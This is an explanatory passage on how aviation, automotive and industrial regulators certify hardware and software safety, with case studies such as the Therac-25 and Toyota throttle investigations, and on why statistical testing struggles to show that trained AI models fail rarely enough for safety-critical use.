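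ISO 26262 is an adaptation of a more general standard, IEC 61508, which engineers use for chemical plants, machinery and other industrial equipment. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. Each level comes with requirements for how engineers develop the system and with a limit on dangerous random failures. The unit of that limit depends on whether the safety function works continuously or waits for an emergency:

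| Safety integrity level | Continuous or frequent use: dangerous failures per hour | Occasional use: chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The speed control of a passenger lift belongs in the middle column because it works continuously. An emergency gas shutoff valve belongs in the last column because it may go unused for years. If a plant needs its valve once in ten years and the valve fails to close once in 1,000 attempts, gas will keep flowing in an emergency about once in 10,000 years. The numbers in the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year.

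Even the lowest level is useful. A valve that fails one time in ten still prevents nine out of ten accidents, which is enough if the remaining risk is acceptable. The required reliability depends on how much risk the function has to remove, so safety-critical parts don't always need to be almost free of failures.

### The rule for airliners

For airliners, the FAA applies a rule known by its number, 25.1309, and it announced the latest version in the Federal Register (2024). Manufacturers start with the functions of the aircraft and not its parts. For the function of slowing down on the runway, they would consider brakes that don't work, brakes that work on one side only, and brakes that come on by themselves during take-off. They then put each of these conditions into one of five classes, according to how bad the result would be:

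| Class | Effect on the people aboard | Probability per flight hour | Expected occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Discomfort | 10⁻³ or less | Once or more in the life of each aircraft |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | Several times among many aircraft of the type |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few | 10⁻⁷ or less | A few times in the life of the whole fleet |
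| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | Never in the life of the whole fleet |

The last limit is the one-in-a-billion figure from Concorde. The limits are approximate, and for the two worst classes the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times higher, because data on component failures are rarely precise.

The ban on single failures that could cause a catastrophe is separate from these limits. The manufacturer has to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, and show that the aircraft would survive. Suppose a company could prove that a valve would break only once in 10 billion flight hours. That would be ten times better than the numerical limit, but the FAA would still normally reject the design if the broken valve alone could bring down the aircraft.

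The single-failure rule applies even when the valve's estimated failure rate seems low enough, because it protects passengers from errors in the estimate as well as from faults in the valve. Ten billion hours is more than a million years, so nobody can have observed such a rate in one valve, and the estimate must come from a calculation that may contain a mistake. The FAA makes an exception only for failures that any experienced engineer would agree won't happen, and it does not let manufacturers use probabilities to argue for one.

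The FAA exempts single failures of aircraft brakes from the probability limits. The danger of a brake failure depends on the runway, the weather, the aircraft's weight and the moment the part breaks, and the agency concluded that this made calculating the outcome or frequency hopeless. It instead requires that a single failure no more than double the distance the aircraft needs to stop. Car standards take the same approach but are somewhat less strict, allowing a car with a failed brake circuit 2.4 times its normal stopping distance.

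Emergency evacuation equipment is exempt from numerical safety targets for a similar reason. An evacuation can unfold in too many ways, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Even the best-known users of these targets stop using them when they have no sound way to calculate the number.

### Failures that nobody notices

The 2024 revision tightened the rules for hidden failures. For example, if a backup pump breaks and no instrument shows it, the aircraft keeps flying with only one working pump. Manufacturers must eliminate such failures where practical. Otherwise, they must normally keep the probability that the fault is present to 1 in 1,000 or less.

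The FAA's guidance includes an example of a design that meets the one-in-a-billion limit but would still be rejected because a hidden fault is present too often. The fault occurs four times per million hours, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is present can reach 4 in 1,000. A second fault has a 1 in 4 million chance of occurring during a flight of two and a half hours. Together, the two faults would destroy the aircraft on about one flight in a billion. Checking for the hidden fault every 250 hours would make the design acceptable.

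The FAA also considers what the crew will do, but it does not estimate the probability of their mistakes because it regards this as unfeasible. If the pilots can recognise a warning and the response does not overload them, the manufacturer may assume that they will respond correctly. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 showed that this assumption can be wrong.

### Fault trees and two brake circuits

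Since no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, engineers have to look for combinations of failures, often by drawing a fault tree. They write the event they fear at the top and work down through its possible causes. They join two causes with an OR gate if either would be enough, and with an AND gate if it takes both. For rare and independent failures, probabilities add at an OR gate and multiply at an AND gate.

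Suppose that each of a car's two brake circuits fails once in 10,000 hours of driving, and that the driver always sees the warning lamp and stops for repairs within the hour. Losing both circuits requires an AND gate:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The two parts fail together once in 100 million hours, the same figure as the hardware limit for grade D, even though each part alone fails 10,000 times as often. A manufacturer would struggle to build a single circuit that reliable, and could hardly prove it had. Testing an ordinary circuit for long enough to see it fail several times is much easier.

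This result depends on the lamp. If the same brakes had no lamp and a mechanic checked them every 100 hours, each circuit would have a 1 in 100 chance of failing between checks. The chance of losing both would be 1 in 10,000 per 100 hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is a hundred times higher than with the lamp.

The multiplication is also valid only if the failures are independent. A mechanic might fill both circuits with the wrong fluid, or old fluid that has absorbed water might boil in both on a long descent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose that 3 percent of each circuit's failures have a cause that disables the other circuit too. The tree now needs an OR gate, because the brakes can fail through two separate faults or through one shared cause:

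(0.97 × 10⁻⁴)² + 0.03 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 0.009 × 10⁻⁶ + 3 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The car now loses all its main brakes about once in 330,000 hours, 300 times as often as before. The shared cause accounts for 99.7 percent of these events, although it is behind only 3 percent of the failures in each circuit. The calculation also shows which improvements would be worth making:

| Design | Loss of all circuits |
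|---|---|
| Two circuits, no shared causes | Once in 100 million hours |
| Two circuits, 3 percent of failures shared | Once in 330,000 hours |
| Three circuits, 3 percent shared by all of them | Once in 330,000 hours |
| Two circuits, each ten times as reliable, 3 percent shared | Once in 3.3 million hours |
| Two circuits, 0.1 percent shared | Once in 9 million hours |

A third circuit would add almost no protection here, because the wrong fluid would disable it too. Separating the two existing circuits more thoroughly would protect better than making each ten times as reliable.

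The 3 percent, however, is a guess. Failures that disable both circuits are too rare for most manufacturers to have good statistics, so engineers often estimate the share from a checklist of questions, such as whether the parts have different designs and whether different people maintain them. IEC 61508 includes such a method, which typically gives results between about half a percent and 10 percent. In the example, that range would change the answer by a factor of about 20. Anyone who sees a very small failure probability for a system with backups should therefore ask how its makers know that the backups are independent.

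In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, but their pipes ran close together in the tail, and the accident disabled all three at once. The pilots steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines, but more than 110 of the 296 people aboard died in the crash landing.

The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The wrong fluid in two circuits therefore counts as one failure, and a single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, however rare it is. Manufacturers have to search for shared causes of failure. They examine each area of the aircraft to see what a leak or a loose part could damage nearby. They study outside events, such as fires, bird strikes and burst tyres, that could hit several systems together.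 They also look for mistakes in design, manufacturing or maintenance that could affect every copy of a part.

### What regulators ask of a part

In both industries, regulators certify how the whole vehicle behaves after a part fails, rather than demanding parts that never fail. This weakens both popular arguments about AI and brakes. People who say that brakes fail too are right about pipes and pumps, but a car that could not stop after one burst pipe would be illegal. An AI developer who uses this argument should be able to explain what happens after the AI makes a mistake and what prevents the mistake from doing serious harm.

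A brake circuit that fails once in 10,000 hours would be unacceptable as a car's only brake, but it can be good enough as one of two. Similarly, a high error rate does not by itself rule out an AI component if something else reliably catches its errors. The objection that nobody would accept brakes that failed as often as AI is therefore only partly right. It is much stronger against a system in which nothing catches the AI's errors before they cause harm.

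This method of certification depends on engineers knowing how a part can fail, on somebody noticing when it does, and on the backup not failing for the same reason. A leaking pipe is an easy case because the fluid level drops, a lamp comes on, and the other circuit is unaffected. An error in the brake software may give no warning, and it will affect both circuits if they run the same program.

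## How do regulators certify software, whose failures come from design and not wear?

Programs don't wear out the way rusting brake pipes do. A mistake in a program is in every copy from the day the program is finished.

A software design error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, even though the rocket carried a backup navigation computer. The main and backup computers were identical and ran software from the Ariane 4. The new rocket's greater horizontal speed produced a number too large for that software to store. The backup computer shut down first, and the main one shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later. Neither computer had a broken part, but the rocket veered off course and broke up.

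Regulators judge a new program mainly by how its developers worked, because they cannot rate its reliability from the records of similar programs, as they can with a valve.

### Objectives in place of a failure rate

The main guidance for airliner software is DO-178C, which committees of engineers and regulators wrote. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, issued by the European aviation regulator, accepts it as a way to satisfy the law, provided the developer meets every objective for the software's level. The level depends on the worst thing that could happen if the software failed, using the same five classes that manufacturers use for the rest of the aircraft. Rapita Systems, which works on software testing, gives the number of objectives for each:

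| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

The objectives require developers to plan the work, write down what the software must do, review each stage and control every version. Developers must also be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An independent check is one done by someone who did not do the work.

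Regulators want catastrophic failures to be a hundred times rarer than hazardous ones. Yet level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has only two more objectives than level B, for software whose failure could be hazardous. The larger difference is that level A requires more independent checks. The list of objectives contains no evidence that this extra effort makes failures a hundred times rarer.

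The FAA approves software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, because dangerous situations often arise when systems interact. Much of the checking is done by the manufacturer's own engineers, whom the FAA has approved for the role. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, acknowledges that this can look like a conflict of interest, but notes that these engineers may know the system better than an outsider would.

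### The strictest coverage test

Developers must also measure how much of the program their tests exercise, a measure called structural coverage. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

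Suppose a program should sound an alarm if the fuel is low or the oil pressure is low. There are four possible tests:

| Test | Fuel low? | Oil pressure low? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Silence |
| 2 | Yes | No | Alarm |
| 3 | No | Yes | Alarm |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Alarm |

Tests 1 and 2 are enough for level B, since the alarm sounds in one and not in the other. But a program that ignored oil pressure would pass both. MC/DC requires tests 1, 2 and 3. Only the fuel changes between tests 1 and 2, and only the oil pressure changes between tests 1 and 3, so a program passes only if each condition affects the alarm. These three tests would still miss a program that wrongly stayed silent when fuel and oil pressure were both low.

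Testing every combination of conditions would also catch that mistake, but each added condition doubles the number of combinations. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report that some aircraft software has decisions with 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years at 100 tests per second. MC/DC generally needs at least 37 tests for 36 conditions, one more than the number of conditions.

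The tests have to come from the written requirements, because tests based on the code would never reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot. If the tests don't reach some of the code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program contains something nobody asked for.

When Rushby wrote in 2011, investigators had not attributed any crash of a passenger flight to a software error. Software had also enabled the ground-proximity warnings that largely eliminated a type of accident that once caused half of aviation deaths. Rushby was unsure how much of this safety record was due to the guidance and how much to experienced companies and a cautious industry.

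When flight software did fail, the cause was almost always a bad requirement, not a programming mistake. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as its designers had specified. Coverage tests can't detect this kind of error because the code meets the requirement.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, although only eleven machines were in use. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened.

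The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, and a turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented the beam from firing in an unsafe state. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. One programmer wrote that software over several years, building on code from an older machine.

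In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and quickly confirmed the other settings. The screen showed that the beam was ready, so she started the treatment. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. She was used to such interruptions and pressed the key to continue. The patient should have received 180 rads (a unit of radiation dose) but had probably received between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months later.

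AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. The hospital began using it again, and in April another patient received a fatal overdose after the same operator made the same correction. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the message, and they found that it depended on how fast she typed.

One part of the program read the chosen mode, then spent about eight seconds setting the magnets for the beam. Another part positioned the turntable. If the operator corrected the mode during those eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam kept its X-ray settings, and the software didn't check whether the two matched. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events happens first. Slow typists never triggered it, and the Tyler machine had treated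 more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident there.

The Therac-20 had the same error. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that its fuses blew whenever new students began practising on it. Leveson and Turner describe how he traced this to unusual ways of editing the settings. The machine's protective circuits had stopped the beam each time, so the error that killed patients on the Therac-25 only blew fuses on the Therac-20. AECL's eventual repairs to the Therac-25 included a hardware circuit that cuts off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the software does.

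Not all later designers drew the same conclusion. In her article *The Therac-25*, published thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that some companies still use.

### What NASA could rule out at Toyota

After many drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves, NHTSA asked NASA to find out whether the electronic throttle could be the cause. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) concentrated on the 2005 Camry. Engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of its code with several automated tools, built models of how the software behaved and tested the results on real cars. They also took six cars whose owners had complained and exposed them to strong electromagnetic interference.

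The engineers found no software error that would open the throttle wide by itself, but they identified two ways it might happen without leaving a fault code. Two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors could together imitate a driver pressing the pedal, or the main processor could malfunction in a way that the monitoring system missed. They found one of the two electrical faults in a complainant's car, where a whisker of tin had caused a short circuit, but they had no evidence that the second was occurring in real use.

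IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood telling reporters, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period." His claim went further than NASA's investigation. NASA wrote that the lack of proof against the throttle system "does not vindicate the system", because no realistic amount of analysis could prove software that complex free of errors. The cars also kept no record of what the software was doing before an incident, so a brief fault could have left no evidence.

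Toyota's own testing could not settle the question either. The company reported 35 million miles of testing, but drivers typically reported unintended acceleration about once in 1.4 billion miles. If software had caused every reported case, and no case had gone unreported, Toyota's tests would have had about a 1 in 40 chance of encountering one.

In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal Camry crash, after an expert for the plaintiffs who had examined the code testified that software faults could leave the throttle open. The case showed that two groups of competent engineers could study similar code and disagree about its safety, though the verdict did not prove that a software fault had left the throttle open in that car.

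NASA pointed to a safeguard in which pressing the brake always closes the throttle, so the driver can stop the car whether the fault is a software error, a short circuit or a stuck pedal. The US Department of Transportation said it would consider requiring this.

### Does software have a failure probability?

Engineers who draw a fault tree for a machine that contains software have to estimate how likely the software is to fail. AECL's 1983 analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that programs do not wear out. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, apparently counting only hardware faults, without justifying the figure. After the accidents, the company assigned every software failure a rate of 1 in 10,000 hours. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* compares this to assuming that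 every kind of fault in a car is equally common.

In *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, Ellims (2024), an engineer who had discussed the matter with FAA representatives, reports that aviation assigns software a failure rate of zero. Regulators consider the true rate impossible to estimate reliably, so they leave it out of the calculation and rely on DO-178C instead. On this account, when a manufacturer calculates that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion hours, the figure covers only the hardware.

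Khlaaf argues that methods built for random breakdowns miss design mistakes, and that using them to measure software safety is technically infeasible. Software has no equivalent to the measured breakdown rates of physical parts.

Reliability theorists such as Bev Littlewood reply that a completely predictable program can still have a meaningful failure probability, because its inputs are unpredictable. The calendar with the leap-year error always goes wrong on 29 February, but someone who opens it on a randomly chosen day has a 1 in 1,461 chance of seeing the error.

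The Therac machines provide evidence for both sides. Fuses on a machine in Chicago blew as often as three times a week when new students arrived, and then not at all for months. The failures had a rate, but it depended on who was using the program as well as on the program itself. AECL said it had tested the Therac-25's software for 2,700 hours, but this was little evidence of how the software would behave with operators who typed faster than the testers.

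Littlewood shows that the probability is meaningful, but he doesn't address Khlaaf's point about finding mistakes. Knowing how often the Therac-25 failed would not have led anyone to the race condition. Khlaaf's claim about feasibility is too broad, because nuclear regulators accept statistical tests of software in protection systems, typically to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Those tests don't establish the much lower failure rates that aviation needs.

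The standards make more limited claims than either side about whether software failure can be quantified. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) quotes an American military standard warning that the failure probability of a software function "cannot be based on historical data". DO-178C says that the likelihood of a software error cannot be quantified "in the same way as for random hardware failures", which leaves open the possibility of quantifying it another way.

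Littlewood and others have proposed one. They ask how likely it is that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long people use it. Rushby gives the resulting formula for a system that acts on demand:

probability of failure ≤ probability that the program is imperfect × probability that it fails if it is imperfect.

Nuclear regulators assume that the program is imperfect, which sets the probability of imperfection to 1, and use tests to limit the probability that an imperfect program fails. Aviation regulators in effect assume that an imperfect program will fail, which sets that second probability to 1, and rely on careful development to make imperfection less likely. This explains how more evidence of careful development could justify a lower failure rate, even though none of the objectives includes one.

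It also shows how heavily aviation relies on careful development. To reach one in a billion this way, a developer would have to be almost certain that the program was perfect. Rushby doubted that DO-178B, the previous version, provided that certainty. Incidents suggested that recent aircraft software failed about once in 10 million hours, or more often. If extensive testing of the whole aircraft had already limited the chance that an imperfect program would fail to 1 in 1,000, the chance that the program was imperfect might be only about 1 in 10,000. These are rough guesses, and they combine failures per hour with failures per demand, but they suggest that flight testing deserves more credit than it receives under the official method.

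### When the program is a trained model

All of these methods depend on people deciding what the program should do. In conventional automatic braking software, designers choose how the car responds to each combination of speed and radar signal, and reviewers can read those choices in the code. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a pedestrian, so developers of a trained model collect thousands of labelled pictures and let an algorithm adjust the model's internal numbers, or weights, until its answers match the labels.

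They can still require the car to detect pedestrians 50 metres away in daylight, but they can't break that requirement down into smaller ones and trace each to a part of the model. In Khlaaf's words, the design determines "only how it learns, but not what it will learn". Mistakes in requirements are already the main weakness of aircraft software, and in a trained model they become gaps in the training examples. If the training pictures include nobody in a wheelchair, reviewers won't find the omission in any document.

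Coverage tests lose their value too. The simplest model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and reports a pedestrian if the total exceeds a threshold. Two pictures, one with a total above the threshold and one with a total below it, would run every line and satisfy the level A criterion, since the code contains a single decision with a single condition. If someone replaced the weights with random numbers, the model would be useless, but two suitable pictures would still give full coverage. Larger neural networks repeat similar arithmetic millions of times, so even one picture can run nearly all the code.

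Researchers have suggested counting how many of a network's artificial neurons the tests activate. In ordinary code, a requirement should explain why each branch exists, so testers can learn something from a branch that no test has run. But no requirement specifies when a particular neuron should be active, so testers who find a neuron that no test activated cannot tell whether anything is wrong.

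Older methods, such as reviews and conventional tests, are still useful for the ordinary software around an AI model. They can find mistakes like one Khlaaf cites, in which a coding error produced an invalid number and caused uncontrolled acceleration. Khlaaf wrote in 2023 that equivalent techniques for the model itself were still undeveloped or in progress.

Engineers drafting aviation guidance for machine learning have reopened the argument about whether software has failure rates. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, notes that the European regulator accepted such rates for trained models in one paper, which seemed to contradict its position that software has none. Rushby's formula suggests a reason to treat trained models differently from other software. Careful development can make it plausible that a short, fully specified program is perfect, but hardly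 anyone would say the same of a model that recognises pedestrians. For such a model, the formula's first factor, the probability that the software is imperfect, is 1, as nuclear regulators assume for all software. The case for the model's safety then depends on how rarely it fails in tests and on whatever protects people when it fails.

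## Can testing show that an AI system fails rarely enough?

The obvious way to show that a trained model rarely fails is to run it many times and count the failures. The rarer the failures must be, the more runs this takes, and aviation's targets require an enormous number.

### How long a failure-free test must be

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and one use has no influence on another. Its chance of getting through n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is very small but the model gets through anyway, the developer can conclude that the true failure rate is probably below p. For small p, the number of failure-free uses needed is

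n ≥ ln(1/a) ÷ p,

where a is the risk of being fooled by luck and 1 − a is the confidence level. The logarithm is about 3.0 at 95 percent confidence and 4.6 at 99 percent, so it takes about 3,000 successes in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence | Time for 99% at ten trials a second |
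|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 461 | 46 seconds |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,610 | 8 minutes |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,100 | 77 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 461,000 | 13 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 53 days |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 461 million | 18 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 15 years |

The confidence level describes the test, though people often misread it as the probability that the model is good enough. If twenty developers each tested a model whose failure rate was exactly at the limit, about one of them would pass the 95 percent test by luck.

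The table shows the best case, in which no trial fails. If the test plan allows one failure, the number of trials needed at 95 percent confidence rises from 3.0 ÷ p to 4.7 ÷ p. Exposing a bad model is much easier, since one that fails once in 100 uses has less than a 1 percent chance of completing 500 trials without a failure.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They used a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or one in 10 billion hours. If a program just met that target, testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait about 114 years.

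Developers normally fix the bugs they find, so a program should improve during testing. Butler and Finelli examined records from six programs whose testers had removed bugs one after another. In one program, the chance of failure fell from 98 percent per input after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. They assumed that this rapid improvement would continue. Even then, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

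They also considered having three teams write the same program separately and using the majority result. If each version failed once in a million runs, and the failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But that assumption is as doubtful here as it was for the brake circuits. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can't easily rule out such shared failures in a very reliable system. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

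Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system makes only one decision a day, and testers can try one every tenth of a second, testing could reach the same target in about 16 months. This could help with an AI system that seldom acts. But the researchers warned that each test of a slow system usually takes longer to run, and that somebody must also check whether each answer is right.

That check is a serious obstacle for AI. At two seconds each, labelling 4.6 billion pictures would take one person about 1,300 working years. The labellers would also have to make fewer than one mistake per billion labels, or the testers could not tell the labellers' errors from the model's.

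Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by examining how well a failure-free period predicts future reliability. If an observer with no prior knowledge of a program sees it run for t hours without failure, they can infer only an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failure. Such an observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours to infer an even chance of a billion more.

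Their data also suggest why further testing improves reliability less and less. In one military-style command and control system, total testing rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units of running time, while the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units. Early testing finds the faults that often cause errors, and those that remain can cause them extremely rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

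Neither paper shows that a program can't be this reliable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that telephone exchanges with complex software had very little downtime, which became apparent because many copies ran for years. They object to claiming such reliability before the product has been used. For more modest claims, Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least some useful cases. Standards are unlikely to require this because it isn't always practical, so developers who only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

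### How far an automated car would have to drive

Cars have a less demanding benchmark than aircraft, because human drivers crash fairly often. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety relative to human drivers. It used American figures for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The distances below are for 95 percent confidence.

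| What the test should show | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's true rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if the car is 20 percent better | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

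The first row uses the formula for a failure-free test, counting each mile as a trial. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. The distance in the last row gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5 percent better than human drivers, that distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

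Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release through test driving alone. The benchmark also changes over time, and the American death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. But by their figures, comparing injury and crash rates takes fewer miles than comparing death rates. Waymo's 220 million miles are enough for useful comparisons of injuries and crashes, but too few to show that its cars meet the benchmark for deaths, even if they had been in no fatal crashes. Much of that evidence comes from a taxi service already carrying passengers, so a regulator who required it before release would have prevented Waymo from collecting it that way.

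### Comparing 97 percent with one in a billion

The National Academies committee illustrated the gap between AI and safety engineering by noting that the best image-recognition program classified 97.0 percent of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, while safety-critical systems needed an error rate of 10⁻⁹. The committee gave no unit for the error rate. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports a similar comparison by the committee's chair, George Pappas.

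Since the first number is per image and targets of 10⁻⁹ are usually per hour, comparing them requires knowing how many images the system processes. Lohn used the example of ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour:

| | Errors per image | Errors per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 97 percent accuracy | 0.03 | 1,080 |
| Aviation's limit for minor failures | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ |
| Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁹ |

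Even the limit for minor failures would require 99.999997 percent accuracy. The program's error rate appears to be 30 million times the limit for catastrophic failures without the conversion, but is about a trillion times that limit with it. By this calculation, the committee's comparison made AI look 36,000 times better than it should have.

But this calculation unrealistically treats every wrong image as a failure of the whole system. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its camera misses the person in ten images in a row. If the errors were independent, a 3 percent error rate would produce ten consecutive misses about six times in 10 quadrillion encounters (6 × 10⁻¹⁶). If the camera missed the same people in every image, for example because of their clothing, ten consecutive misses would occur in 3 encounters out of 100. The accuracy figure is the same in both cases, so an engineer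 can't use it alone to work out how often the car will hit someone.

The 97.0 percent, which the committee took from a 2019 paper, also makes the programs seem more accurate than they were. When Lohn wrote a year later, the best programs scored in the upper 80s if testers counted only the first answer, and in the upper 90s if the correct label could be anywhere among a program's five best guesses. The committee's figure must therefore allow five guesses, which would be of little use for deciding whether a car should brake.

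### How often recent systems make mistakes

Newer tests more closely match what AI systems do, but their error rates are also easy to misread. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained YOLOv12, a recent object detector, on photographs taken from cars in varied weather. The detector found 16,101 of the people in the test photographs and missed 8,549, or 35 percent.

The researchers counted each person in each picture separately, however far away. A moving car would see the same person many times, so the result doesn't mean that a car with this detector would fail to notice a third of pedestrians. The researchers also trained the detector themselves on one graphics card, so its results are weak evidence about the best commercial systems. For their detector, though, the 35 percent is precise to within about one percentage point. Measuring an error rate this high takes only thousands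 of examples, not a billion trials, and is enough to show that the detector could not control the brakes alone.

For chatbots, the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", based on difficult factual questions. The rate is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong. The paper that introduced the test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives both accuracy and hallucination rates for several models then available, from which the other figures follow:

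| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 39% | 49% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 39% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 26% | 16% | 22% | 42% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate because it declined many more questions. When it did answer, it was right slightly less often than GPT-5.

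Even the share of all questions that a model gets wrong is only an error rate per difficult question. To convert it into errors per hour, a regulator would need to know how often users ask such questions, and to convert it into a rate of harm, what users do with the answers. The test is useful for comparing models, and a low rate suggests that a model often recognises when it doesn't know, but a regulator could not use the test to check a safety target.

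### A proposal to certify AI by sampling

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem propose a test designed for regulators. A public authority first sets the highest failure probability it will permit and the range of inputs over which the model must meet that limit. The developer then samples inputs from this range and calculates an upper bound on the model's failure rate. The model passes if the bound is no higher than the limit.

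Levy and Perl illustrate this with an automatic braking system that must recognise pedestrians. The authority sets a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and divides it among three sources of trouble: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. It weights each by how often cars encounter it. The developer then tests the model as follows:

1. Draw a sample of pedestrian pictures that the model classifies correctly.
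2. Make many altered copies of each picture, with added glare, scratches or noise.
3. Record the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy.
4. Check that these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and transform them mathematically if they don't.
5. Use the curve to estimate how often an alteration would make the model misclassify the picture.
6. Average the estimates over all the pictures and add a margin for sampling error.

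The proposal has two advantages. The authority has to state openly how much risk it accepts, and an independent laboratory can repeat the test without access to the model's internal workings. But Levy and Perl did not test a real braking system, and the test in their example would be extremely hard to carry out.

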